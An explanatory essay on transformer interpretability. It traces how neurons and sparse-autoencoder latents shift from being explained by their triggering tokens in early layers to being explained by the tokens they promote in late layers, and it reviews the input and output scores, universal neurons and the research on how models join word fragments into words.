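# From input-tuned to output-tuned features across the depth of a transformer

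## How a unit in a transformer reads and writes

A transformer language model takes text and scores every word or word fragment that could come next. It passes the text through a stack of layers, each with thousands of small parts. Interpretability researchers, who study what these parts do, can describe a part by the text that makes it respond or by the next words it makes more or less likely. The better description usually shifts from the triggering text in the first layers to the effect on the next word in the last layers. It is harder to tell how much of this shift comes from the models and how much from the methods used to measure it.

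### From tokens to scores

A model's vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens, which include common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. From then on, each position in the text has its own running vector, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) works out this view of the transformer in detail.

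Each layer has an attention part followed by a feed-forward network (also called an MLP), and both add their output to the stream. In words, the update equation in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) is:

stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

A component "reads" from the residual stream by taking a linear projection of it and "writes" by adding a vector to it. Since the stream changes only by addition, at any depth it equals the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. An added vector stays in the stream unless a later component adds its negative.

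Attention heads carry information from one position to another, while the feed-forward network processes each position separately. So a feed-forward neuron at the "ing" of "Trend|ing" can react to the whole word only because an attention head has already brought information about "Trend" to that position.

After the last layer, the model rescales the final vector (layer normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector per token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the rescaled vector with a token's unembedding vector is that token's score, or logit. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives probabilities. Some models, such as GPT-2, have tied embeddings, which means they use the same matrix to embed input tokens and to compute logits.

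### Neurons and dictionary latents

A neuron is one hidden element of a feed-forward network. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, describe it by its input weights, a nonlinearity and its output weights. Call the input weights r, the read direction, and the output weights w, the write direction. Given a stream vector x, the neuron computes an activation

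a = σ(r · x + b)

and adds a × w to the stream. The constant b comes out of training, and σ is a function that pushes negative values to zero or close to it. GPT2-medium, a small model, has 98,304 of these neurons. Nothing in the architecture ties r to w, so a neuron can respond to one thing and write something quite different.

Neurons are awkward to study one at a time because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, spent a minute or two on each of a few hundred neurons from ordinary transformers, and found a single plausible rule behind the strongest activations for only about 35% of them. The usual remedy is to train a second, wider network on the model's internal vectors. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a vector from the model, converts it into a much longer list of activations, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds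 the vector from the few that are not. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give the two steps in a form equivalent to this:

activations a = σ(E x + b)

rebuilt vector = D a + c

Each element of the list is a dictionary latent, or latent for short, which many papers call a "feature". Each latent has a read direction, which is its row of the encoder matrix E and determines how strongly it activates on x. It also has a write direction, which is its column of the decoder matrix D and is the vector it contributes to the rebuilt sum. "Unit" means a neuron or a latent in statements that apply to both.

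A transcoder has the same architecture as a sparse autoencoder (SAE), but is trained to predict a feed-forward network's output from that network's input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train transcoders with a penalty that keeps most activations at zero. In a blind comparison on one layer of Pythia-410M, they judged 41 of 50 transcoder latents interpretable, against 38 of 50 SAE latents. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer version in which each latent reads at one layer and writes to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and every later one, so it has several write directions.

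The choice of target affects what a write direction means. An SAE latent's decoder column is a component of the same vector that the encoder reads. If the latent detects "the current word is X", its decoder column tends to represent that too. A transcoder latent's decoder column is a component of what the feed-forward network adds in response to its input, so it is closer to a neuron's output weights.

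### Two explanations for every unit

A unit has a read direction and a write direction, so researchers can explain both what activates it and what it writes. To find what activates it, they can run the model over a large body of text and collect the passages on which the unit activates most. They can also use the weights alone. For example, Dunefsky and colleagues take the dot product of a latent's encoder row with every token's embedding, and call the result a de-embedding. For one latent in the first feed-forward layer of GPT2-small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so it presumably activates on Polish and similar surnames.

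The standard tool for the second explanation is vocabulary projection, which multiplies the write direction by the unembedding matrix to give one number per token. People also call this applying the logit lens to weights. The logit lens began as a way to inspect the stream itself, by treating a vector from the middle of the model as if it were the output of the last layer. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) describes that step for every layer. Arad and colleagues put the decoder column through the final layer normalisation first, whereas Gurnee and colleagues multiply the output weights directly. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), human labellers see both kinds of evidence for each transcoder latent: the texts that maximise it and the tokens at the top and bottom of its projection.

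For example, a toy transformer might have a vocabulary of four tokens, a three-dimensional residual stream and no layer normalisation. One of its neurons has read direction r = (2, 0, −1), write direction w = (0, 1, −0.5), no bias, and a nonlinearity that sets negative inputs to zero.

| Token | Embedding | r · embedding | Unembedding | Vocabulary projection of w |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
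| st | (1.5, 0, 1) | 2 | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| rag | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | (0, 2, 1) | 1.5 |
| app | (0, 1, 1) | −1 | (0, 1, 2) | 0 |
| the | (0.5, 0, 1) | 0 | (1, 0, 1) | −0.5 |

The projection for "rag" is 0×0 + 1×2 + (−0.5)×1 = 1.5, and the other rows work the same way. You can describe this neuron as one that fires on "st", based on the middle column, or as one that promotes "rag" and slightly demotes "the", based on the last column.

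When the text ends in "st", the stream is (1.5, 0, 1) and the activation is 2×1.5 − 1×1 = 2. The neuron adds 2 × w = (0, 2, −1), and the stream becomes (1.5, 2, 0). The score of "rag" rises from 1 to 4, and this increase of 3 is the activation times the projection. The score of "the" drops from 2.5 to 1.5, and the other two scores don't change. The probability of "rag" after the softmax rises from about 10% to about 77%.

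### Direct and indirect effects

That calculation gives the neuron's direct effect on the scores, where its vector passes along the residual stream to the unembedding matrix unchanged. In a one-layer model a neuron has no other effect, as Elhage and colleagues point out in *Softmax Linear Units*. One of their one-layer neurons fires on base64 text (binary data encoded as letters and digits). Its projection raises the scores of tokens made of random mixed-case letters and lowers those of common English words. The neuron's input and output together amount to a single rule, that base64 is likely to be followed by more base64.

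In a deeper model, later layers also read what the neuron wrote, and what they add in response is the neuron's indirect effect. For example, we can add a second neuron after the first in the toy model, with read direction (0, 1, 0) and write direction (0, −1, 0). If the first neuron doesn't fire, the second has activation 0. If the first fires on "st", the second has activation 2 and adds (0, −2, 0). The score of "rag" is then 0, compared with 1 when neither neuron fires. So the first neuron has a direct effect of +3 on "rag", an indirect effect of −4, and a total effect of −1, even though its vocabulary projection for "rag" is still +1.5.

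The second neuron is contrived, but trained models contain similar ones. In their 2021 paper, Elhage and colleagues mention neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions, and guess that these neurons delete information from the stream. Gurnee and colleagues later found that almost all the neurons that activate very often in the small models they studied have weights like this, and that most of them are in the first quarter of the network.

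A unit's main effect can also be indirect. Ameisen and colleagues had an 18-layer model complete the acronym of an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, with "DAG". The latents that respond to "Analytics" raised the score of "DAG" mostly through other latents in layer 13 and beyond. Dunefsky and colleagues calculate the exact size of such a link between two transcoder latents at the same position as the earlier latent's activation times the dot product of its decoder column with the later latent's encoder row. Other links run through attention heads to later positions in the text, where a vocabulary projection cannot detect them.

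Researchers measure a unit's total effect by ablation, which means setting its activation to zero and running the rest of the model again. This takes one run per unit and position, so they often start with attribution, a linear estimate that needs less compute. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.8 between the two in its case studies on Claude 3 Sonnet.

Projecting a unit's write direction onto the tokens can miss its effect, even in the last layer. Gurnee and colleagues describe a last-layer neuron with a large write direction and almost no projection onto any token. When they raised its activation, the final layer normalisation shrank all the scores together and the model's prediction became less certain.

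Steering means changing a model's output by adding a chosen direction, such as a latent's decoder column, to the residual stream while the model runs. The added vector passes through every remaining layer, so steering has both direct and indirect effects.

### The depth claim

According to Ameisen and colleagues, input features, which activate on a specific token or a group of closely related tokens, are common in early layers. Output features, which promote a specific token or group of tokens as the continuation, are common in late layers. Features in the middle layers are more abstract and take more work to label. Arad and colleagues, who score latents on both input and output behaviour, report the same shift with depth in two Gemma 2 models. Sorting features into these three types is now part of ordinary labelling practice. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) lists the same types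 in its instructions to the labelling model. It also instructs the model to rely mainly on the triggering text, because the promoted tokens can be noisy.

This claim is about how common each kind of unit is at each depth. Units at every depth have both a read direction and a write direction, and many don't fit the pattern. Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons for negation, plurals and verb forms were not concentrated in any part of the network. *ScopeSAE* (2026) sorts features by meaning and separately identifies which layers they draw on. Features for word families came mostly from shallow layers, as expected, but 34.8% came from deep ones.

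A related claim concerns whole layers rather than individual units. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) intervened on three models as they worked on a task about months. Changes aimed at the input mattered in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and changes aimed at the prediction mattered after that. A layer can behave this way even if most of its units fit neither description.

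### Where the idea came from

The practice of explaining a neuron by both what it reads and what it writes goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020). They noticed that a feed-forward layer has almost the same form as a key-value memory, which compares an input with stored keys and returns a weighted sum of the matching values. In those terms, each neuron's read direction is a key and its write direction is a value. They conjectured that a key captures a pattern in the preceding text and its value represents the tokens likely to follow that pattern.

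If every neuron's value matched the continuations of its key's trigger texts, every neuron would be both input-tuned and output-tuned, whatever its depth. In Geva and colleagues' 16-layer model, the values began to match these continuations in the upper layers but hardly did so in the lower ten. One possible reason they gave is that the lower layers may not use the same vector space as the output, in which case projecting their values onto the vocabulary gives nothing meaningful. They called their own assumption of one shared space naive, so doubt about the measuring method dates from the first report of the pattern.

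The suggestion that neurons do different jobs at different depths comes from *Softmax Linear Units*. The paper is mainly about an activation function designed to make neurons easier to interpret, and its remarks on depth come from browsing models of 16 to 64 layers that use it. Elhage and colleagues found early neurons that join tokens into words, such as one that fires on the "ing" of "Trend|ing", and three that each fire on "die" in a different language (German, Dutch or Afrikaans). The paper calls this de-tokenization. In the middle layers they found more abstract neurons, including one only for numbers that count people. Late neurons often turned words back into tokens, which the paper calls re-tokenization. One in the last layer fires on "st" and makes "rag" more likely as the next token, as in "st|rag|glers", and another fires on "n" and does the same for "app", as in "n|app|ies".

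Elhage and colleagues rightly described all this as "very preliminary". They hand-picked the examples and made no systematic comparison with ordinary transformers, whose early neurons they had mostly failed to understand. The "st" neuron also has both a clear trigger and a clear effect, much like the neuron in the toy model. They interpret such neurons, when they occur late in the network, as spelling out a word the model has already selected. This interpretation is sensible, but it relies on the neurons being late, so the example is not independent evidence that output-tuned neurons come late.

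## Input and output scores for dictionary latents

Testing the depth claim requires a score for each unit and a sample that wasn't hand-picked. Arad and colleagues computed two scores for dictionary latents drawn at random from every layer of two models. The input score measures how well a latent's write direction matches the tokens that trigger it. The output score measures how strongly the latent promotes the tokens it projects to.

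### How to compute the scores

Both scores use the same list L, the 20 tokens with the highest values in the latent's vocabulary projection. Arad and colleagues assume that L faithfully explains the latent's role, and both scores depend on that assumption.

The input score also needs text that activates the latent. Arad and colleagues take this from Neuronpedia, a public website with activating passages for the latents of many dictionaries, and use between 20 and 100 sentences per latent. From each sentence they keep only the token on which the latent activates most strongly. Then:

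input score = (top activating tokens that are in L) / (all top activating tokens)

For example, suppose L has four tokens, "ice", "Ice", "frozen" and "cold", and there are ten sentences. The latent activates most strongly on "ice" in six of them, on "snow" in two, on "frozen" in one and on "winter" in one. Seven of these ten tokens are in L, so the input score is 0.7. "Snow" does not count, despite its similar meaning, because only exact tokens match.

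Arad and colleagues write this formula with sets, but they evidently count repeated tokens. Many of their published scores are multiples of 1/45, such as 0.822 (37/45), and a list of 20 cannot contain 37 different tokens.

The output score comes from an intervention. Arad and colleagues give the model the prompt "In my experience,", which doesn't suggest any particular topic, and then amplify the latent:

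1. At the latent's layer, the autoencoder converts the stream vector into its long list of activations.
2. They find the largest activation of any latent in that list, multiply it by 10, and add the result to the activation of the latent they are testing.
3. The decoder rebuilds the stream vector from the changed list, and the model runs on from there to its next-token probabilities.

They then look for the best-placed token in L, meaning the one the model ranks highest. If this token has probability p and rank r among the V tokens of the vocabulary, its rank-weighted probability is

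P = (1 − r/V) × p

and the output score is the change in P:

output score = P with the latent amplified − P without amplification

To continue the example, suppose the vocabulary has 1,000 tokens and "ice" is the best-placed token in L. Without amplification, it has rank 200 and probability 0.001, so P = 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0008. With amplification, it has rank 2 and probability 0.3, so P = 0.998 × 0.3 = 0.2994. The output score is the difference, 0.2986.

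The rank weight hardly matters in the real models. Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so even a token at rank 1,000 has a weight of 0.996. A token at rank r also can't have a probability above 1/r, because at least r tokens are as probable as it is. The weight therefore never lowers P by more than 1/V, or about 0.000004. In practice the output score is just the rise in one token's probability. That probability is close to zero before amplification on a neutral prompt, so Arad and colleagues can skip the unamplified run. Each latent then takes about six seconds on one GPU.

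Because the score depends on one token's probability, it can miss real effects. A latent that spread all the probability evenly over the 20 tokens in L would score only 0.05. A latent can also raise a token's logit a lot without making the token likely. If a token starts at a probability of 0.00001 and its logit rises by 5 while the others don't change, its probability rises to only about 0.0015.

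L reflects only the latent's direct effect, whereas the amplified run shows its total effect. So a high output score means the two agree, at least for one token. Early latents have more layers between them and the output, so the two effects can differ more.

### The profile across layers

Arad and colleagues applied the scores to the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, an open-weight model family from Google. They took the dictionaries from Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for these models, using the version with about 16,000 latents per layer. They sampled 100 latents from each layer, for a total of 2,600 in the smaller model and 4,200 in the larger one.

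The two models have similar profiles. In the first half of the layers, latents tend to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, input scores are near zero and output scores are much higher. Both scores are low in the layers in between.

The profile describes the median latent at each layer, and individual latents can be far from it. About 60% of the latents have output scores below 0.01, and even in the later layers the scores vary enough for Arad and colleagues to use them to choose which latents to steer with.

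They suggest that latents in the middle layers play intermediate roles, neither tied to the input tokens nor strongly promoting output tokens. That may well be right, but L could also describe poorly what these latents do. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *From Input to Output* that in the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B, neither the triggering text nor the vocabulary projection reliably described what a latent did to the output. We would expect a latent to score low on both measures if it had an important effect that L failed to capture.

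### The "primary" and "hair" latents

Two latents illustrate the contrast. Five spellings of "primary" top the list for latent 9508 in layer 8, which has an input score of 0.822 and an output score of 0.000005. Five forms of "hair" top the list for latent 8827 in layer 22, which has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808.

Arad and colleagues steered the model with each latent at several strengths on the prompt "She saw a". At low strength, both latents produced the same sentence about a woman dressed in black. At a well-chosen strength, the "hair" latent produced a fluent sentence about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. At high strength, the model only repeated "hair".

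The "primary" latent never produced a sensible text about anything primary. At medium strength the model wrote about a teacher, and at high strength it mostly repeated "school". Arad and colleagues count the teacher text as no effect, though it might be an early sign of the repetition of "school". They point out that the model would continue with "school" if the previous word had been "primary".

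So the "primary" latent affects the output even though its output score is almost zero. Amplifying it seems to make later layers process the current word as if it were "primary" and then predict a likely next word. "School" is presumably not among the latent's 20 projected tokens, or the output score would have been higher. In the previous section's terms, the latent has a large indirect effect on "school" but little direct effect.

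This also helps explain why high input and output scores rarely occur together. If a latent has a high input score, its list consists largely of its own trigger tokens. To also get a high output score, it would normally have to make the model produce one of those tokens next. But a latent that represents the current word is mainly useful for predicting the next word, and English text rarely repeats a word immediately. Given how the scores are defined, I would therefore expect some separation between them in any language model.

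### Latents that score high on both

When Arad and colleagues plot one score against the other, most latents lie close to one of the two axes. A few have high values of both, and these five come from Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers:

| Layer | Latent | Words that dominate the list | Listed word the model produces | Input score | Output score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 6824 | have, has, had | been | 0.911 | 0.126 |
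| 13 | 9105 | enter, entry | into | 0.778 | 0.387 |
| 17 | 15607 | long | term | 0.867 | 0.354 |
| 18 | 6820 | contact | lenses | 0.867 | 0.215 |
| 20 | 448 | mission | statement | 0.867 | 0.299 |

When Arad and colleagues amplified the "contact" latent, the model repeatedly wrote "lenses" instead of writing about contact. "Lenses" is eighteenth on the latent's list, below many spellings and translations of "contact", but the output score is based on whichever listed token the model ranks highest. The other four latents work the same way. Each one's list contains mostly trigger words, plus a word that often follows them.

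The "contact" latent therefore looks much like the "primary" latent. When amplified, each promotes a common continuation of the word it responds to. The "contact" latent has an output score of 0.215 because "lenses" was in the top 20, while the "primary" latent has a score near zero because "school" apparently was not. A different cutoff for the list could easily have changed which of them counted as having both high input and high output scores.

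Arad and colleagues tested this explanation with pointwise mutual information, a standard measure of how strongly two words go together:

PMI(x, y) = log( p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)) )

Here p(x, y) is how often the two words occur together, and p(x) × p(y) is how often they would by chance. PMI is zero for unrelated words and positive for pairs like "contact" and "lenses". For each latent, the token at the top of its list was compared with the tokens the model generated under steering.

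Latents with an input score of at least 0.1 had clearly higher PMI, regardless of their output score. Latents with an output score of at least 0.1 and an input score below 0.1 had negative PMI on average. Arad and colleagues attribute the negative PMI to successful steering, because the generated token is often the top listed token itself, and a word seldom follows itself in ordinary text.

The result fits the idea that latents with high input scores promote continuations of their trigger words, but the test was small. It covered only the 100 to 200 token pairs per model that had a ready-made PMI value.

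### What a score of zero means

The toy neuron from earlier fires on "st" and promotes "rag". If L had one token, it would be "rag", while the top activating token would be "st", so the input score would be 0 even though the neuron has a clear trigger. The input score tests whether a unit promotes the tokens that activate it. A latent therefore scores 0 if it has no recognisable trigger, or if it has a clear trigger but promotes different tokens.

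The fall in input scores with depth therefore shows only that late latents stop promoting the tokens that activate them. These latents could still be easy to describe by the text that activates them. For example, the "hair" latent might fire on adjectives that tend to come before "hair" and still have an input score of 0.

Latents with different triggers and outputs appear to be common. Liu and colleagues used a language-model agent to write separate descriptions of what activates a latent and what it promotes under amplification. They took 250 latents from five layers of Gemma-2-2B, again from 16,000-latent Gemma Scope dictionaries, and both descriptions passed their tests for 215 of them. They then compared the two meanings:

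- In 29.3% of cases the meanings matched. One latent in layer 24 responds to construction materials and promotes words like "mortar" and "limestone".
- In 63.7% the meanings differed but had a clear connection. One in layer 12 responds to tourism and promotes destinations such as "Malibu" and "Kauai".
- In the remaining 7% there was no established connection. One in layer 0 responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

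If the tourism latent's list also consists of place names, its input score would be close to zero despite its obvious trigger. The percentages are approximate, since a language model helped sort the pairs, and two researchers who independently labelled 40 latents agreed on only 70% of them. The percentages also can't be converted directly into input scores, which compare exact tokens and use the projection instead of an intervention. In early layers the projected tokens often resemble the trigger tokens, so a latent could have a high input score and still promote something else when amplified.

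A near-zero output score also needs careful interpretation, because even first-layer latents can have describable effects. Liu and colleagues measured how much of a latent's effect on token logits their descriptions covered, with a penalty for covering tokens that the latent suppressed. The average was 0.64 in layer 0 and 0.73 in layer 24, where 1 is perfect. These results may differ from Arad and colleagues' near-zero scores partly because Liu and colleagues amplified each latent in prompts that already activated it. The averages are also probably inflated, because their agent had up to ten rounds to improve its descriptions against the same measure.

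Liu and colleagues also use the names "Input score" and "Output score", but their scores grade a written description of a latent, while Arad and colleagues' scores grade the latent itself. *SAEExplainer* (2026) uses the same two names for evaluating explanations of Gemma-2-9B latents. Between 70% and 90% of the model's depth, its Input score stays above 80% while its Output score falls to its lowest point. This doesn't conflict with Arad and colleagues' profile, which it appears to reverse, because it measures how well one explainer describes the latents.

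### Other models and other dictionaries

Arad and colleagues acknowledge three limits to their study. They used only one model family, Gemma 2. They used only residual-stream dictionaries, not ones trained on the outputs of attention or feed-forward layers. And they steered with one latent at a time, although several latents together might reinforce or interfere with one another.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, come closest to a replication on another model family, though with different measures. They project each latent's write weights onto the vocabulary, as Arad and colleagues do, and apply a de-embedding to its read weights.

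For each projection, they check whether the top tokens form a coherent group. A latent passes if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and embeddings, and if its scores concentrate on a few tokens. They set the write-side thresholds at the median values for a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The pass rates depend on that choice, but how they vary across layers barely changed when the thresholds were moved between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

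In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the share of latents with coherent write-side tokens rises from close to zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last. The share with coherent read-side tokens starts very high and becomes negligible after the first third of the model. This is good support for the general shift from input-tuned to output-tuned features, because neither measure requires a latent's read and write tokens to match.

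In Gemma 2, both projections give a U-shape, with many coherent latents in the early and late layers and fewer in the middle. The write-side pass rate averages 24% across layers in the 2B model and 26% in the 9B model. The U-shape agrees reasonably well with Arad and colleagues' results. The high input scores they report would account for the early peak and the high output scores for the late one, with both scores low in between.

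However, Arad and colleagues' input score would probably not show the same early peak in Llama. The score depends on L containing the trigger tokens, and Liu and Deng found hardly any coherent write-side lists in Llama's early layers. They attribute this difference between the models to Gemma 2's tied embeddings, which Llama-3.1-8B lacks. Input scores in those layers would be low despite very clear triggers, so the raw scores may not be comparable between model families.

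Liu and Deng also tested whether the write-side lists predict causal effects. In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, they zeroed latents that passed the coherence test on the prompts that activated them most. They paired each one with a latent that failed the test but was active at the same position. Removing the coherent latent changed the logit of its own top token more in 88% to 100% of the pairs, depending on the model and layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the other latents. This is evidence that the lists contain causal information, but a logit change of 0.8 might barely change the output score.

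Liu and Deng's dictionaries also come from the residual stream, so their results may not apply to attention or feed-forward dictionaries. Researchers could test this with the publicly available dictionaries for the attention and feed-forward outputs of every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Transcoders would be especially useful to test because their latents don't have to reconstruct the vector they read, so their input scores might be low even in early layers.

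## Early-layer units explained by the tokens that trigger them

Arad and colleagues' scores show how latents change with depth, but not what the early ones detect. The most detailed evidence on that comes from neurons. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that reappear across training runs of the same model, expecting these to be easier to interpret.

### Neurons that reappear across training runs

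"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" took five GPT2-medium models that differed only in their random seed and ran each on the same 100 million tokens. For every neuron in the first model, it correlated the neuron's activations with those of every neuron in the other four models and kept the best match from each.

A high correlation isn't conclusive on its own, because two layers can carry the same information even if their individual neurons don't correspond. As a baseline, Gurnee and colleagues mixed the neurons of each layer at random, which roughly amounts to rotating the layer's activation vector, and looked for the best match among the mixtures. Then:

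excess correlation = average best match among neurons − average best match among random mixtures

A neuron's excess correlation is the average correlation of its best matches among neurons minus the average for its best matches among mixtures. Averages of 0.8 and 0.2, for example, give an excess correlation of 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, though they say no threshold is principled. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons are universal, or about 1.3%. The share is almost the same in Pythia-160M, but 4.16% in GPT2-small.

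Universal neurons are usually inactive and occasionally very active, as you would expect if each detects one specific thing. For neurons in general, the best match in another copy of the model tended to be at a similar depth. This is useful evidence that neurons specialise by depth, because it doesn't depend on projecting anything onto the vocabulary.

To label the universal neurons, Gurnee and colleagues inspected many by hand and then wrote several hundred automated tests. Each test gives every token in the text a yes or no label, such as whether it contains a digit. The score is the share of the neuron's variance that the label removes:

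variance reduction = 1 − [(1 − β) × variance on "no" tokens + β × variance on "yes" tokens] / overall variance

Here β is the fraction of tokens labeled "yes". For example, suppose two of ten tokens contain a digit, and a neuron has activations of 4 and 6 on those two and 0 on the rest. The variance is 4.2 overall, 1 on the digit tokens, and 0 on the others, so the score is 1 − (0.2 × 1)/4.2, or about 0.95. An irrelevant label would score close to 0.

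### What the early neurons detect

The most common family is single-token neurons, which activate almost exclusively when the current token is a particular word or word fragment. Most are in the first two of the model's 24 layers. Every token already has its own embedding, but Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the embedding lacks room for everything the model needs to represent about a token, and that these neurons extend it. For example, a common word like "on" often has four different tokens, depending on capitalisation and whether a space comes before it. Some neurons respond to all the variants alike, and others respond to them differently.

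Alphabet neurons are a subclass of these. Each one activates most strongly on a single letter and less strongly on tokens that begin with it. Gurnee and colleagues found universal alphabet neurons for 18 of the 26 English letters.

Position neurons respond to how far into the text a token is, regardless of what the token is. They are mostly in the first three layers. Gurnee and colleagues found them by measuring how well the position predicts whether a neuron is on. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) had developed this method in *Neurons in Large Language Models* for OPT, a family of models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. In the second layer of the smallest OPT model, ten such neurons divide all the positions among themselves, and none is redundant. Their output doesn't appear to favour any meaningful set of tokens, so neither the triggering text nor the promoted tokens would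 describe them well.

Previous-token neurons respond to features of the token before the current one, such as whether it contains a comma. They are most common in layers 4 to 6. They rely on attention heads to copy information forward from that token, which fits their slightly later location. Neurons for grammatical features such as plurals occur at all depths.

These families describe only a small minority of neurons, and the tests find some kinds better than others because a test for a token or a letter is much easier to write than one for a topic. However, Gurnee and colleagues ran the same tests on every layer, so this bias can't by itself explain why single-token neurons are mostly in the early layers.

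The architecture partly explains why early-layer units respond to particular tokens. In Pythia models, the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer run in parallel (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024, *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*). The neurons in the first layer therefore receive information only about the current token.

### Neurons that suppress the token they detect

Voita and colleagues also searched OPT for token detectors. They counted a neuron as one if between one and five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations, and if it activated at least 95% of the time when one of those tokens appeared. OPT's neurons output exactly zero when they are off, so no cutoff is needed to decide whether a neuron has activated.

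The largest model has 5,351 token detectors. That is a small number, since a single layer has over 35,000 neurons, but many neurons in the first half of the model, including over 70% of those in some layers, stayed inactive across more than 20 million tokens of text. Each detector typically responds to variants of one word, and different layers mostly cover different words. No single layer detects more than about 1,500 tokens, but the layers together detect over 10,000.

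Voita and colleagues then projected the detectors' write directions onto the vocabulary and looked at both ends of the list:

| Layer | Detects | Promotes | Suppresses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | title, titles | holder, holders | title, titles |
| 5 | weather | patterns, conditions | weather |
| 10 | school, schools | girl, boy, district | school, schools |

The promoted tokens are plausible continuations, but over 80% of the token detectors suppress their own triggers. Voita and colleagues conclude that these neurons remove the identity of the current token from the residual stream, which has to end up representing the next token. They inferred this from the weights and didn't intervene on the neurons, so later layers could still change the effect.

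If they are right, "fires on *school*" is accurate but incomplete, because it would describe both a neuron that adds more of the "school" direction and one that subtracts it. The "school" neuron would also get an input score of 0, unlike many of the early SAE latents that Arad and colleagues tested.

In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) compared the read and write directions of neurons in 12 models and found what looks like the opposite. In the early-middle layers, most neurons whose read and write directions are clearly related add back roughly the direction they detect, while those in later layers more often remove it. They think the early-middle neurons enrich the model's representation of a concept, which is one of the first steps in recalling facts about it.

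Both findings could be correct, because token detectors are a small and unusual group and most neurons in a layer could behave differently. The findings also use different measures, since a neuron's read direction need not match the unembedding vector of the token that triggers it. So I would not assume that early units in general reinforce or erase their triggers.

### Joining tokens into words and names

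Many words and nearly all full names consist of several tokens, so some attention heads must combine those tokens. Lad and colleagues measured attention to the previous five tokens in the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi model families and found that it's greatest in the early layers.

Lad and colleagues also compared 16-token sequences that end in a four-token word with sequences that don't. In Pythia-2.8B, head 5 in layer 2 attends from the last token of the word to its earlier tokens, most strongly to the first. It doesn't do this in the other sequences. They call this a "subjoiner" head. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) calls such heads "subword merging heads" and places them near the bottom of the network. These heads matter for the second and later fragments of a word, and very little for other tokens. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) distinguishes them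 from previous-token heads, which attend to the preceding token whether or not it's part of the same word and can help join two-token names.

You can see some of this in the weights without running the model. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, split the attention scores in GPT-2's first layer into six terms. One term depends on which two tokens are involved, apart from a rescaling:

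token affinity = (current token's embedding) × W × (earlier token's embedding) / rescaling

W combines the head's query and key weights, which determine what it attends to. For the current token "iens", two of the highest affinities in head 7 are with "sap" and "Al", which make "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "Jackson", they include "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". Two other terms depend on position and favour nearby tokens. Together with W, they direct attention to related tokens nearby. Kamoda and colleagues leave open how the model avoids joining complete words to their neighbours.

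The best causal evidence comes from Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. They took words that are single tokens in Llama-2-7B, split each into two tokens, and compared the split word with the intact one. They measured canonicity, the cosine similarity between the two residual streams at layer 30 of 32. The split "po|or" scores 0.91, so the model has mostly recovered "poor", but "err|or" scores only 0.48. Canonicity also predicts whether the split changes the model's next-token prediction. In the top fifth of splits by canonicity, the most likely next token matches the one for the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the bottom fifth.

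Busigin and Pinter then copied activations at the last token from successful splits into failed ones, and measured how far the result moved towards the successful word:

| Pair | Token in common | Layer-1 attention output copied | Layer-1 feed-forward output copied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| po\|or, err\|or | last | 53% of the gap closed | smaller effect |
| fo\|lder, fo\|od | first | 1% | 53% |

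Attention therefore brings in information about the earlier token, and the feed-forward network combines it with the last token. Layer 1 is the second layer, since layers are numbered from zero. As a control, copying the attention output between ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat" closed only 6% of the gap, compared with 51% for split words on the same measure.

Longer words take more layers, but not many more. Even for words in six pieces, the residual stream after layer 6 closed 80% of the gap. The intermediate tokens pass information along, and *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) similarly finds that models tend to assemble prefixes before the full word. Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in all twelve models they tested. The process took 1 to 5 layers in models with rotary position encoding, which represents relative positions, and 5 to 10 in models that learn a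 vector for each absolute position, so "early" refers to different depths in different models.

It's less clear whether individual neurons assemble words from their tokens, as Elhage and colleagues' neuron for "Trend|ing" would suggest. Busigin and Pinter scaled the layer-1 feed-forward output and saw canonicity change smoothly, which they argue rules out a discrete lookup of stored words. I don't find this convincing, because they scaled the output after the neurons had fired. Even if a single neuron looked up the whole word, scaling its output could still change canonicity smoothly.

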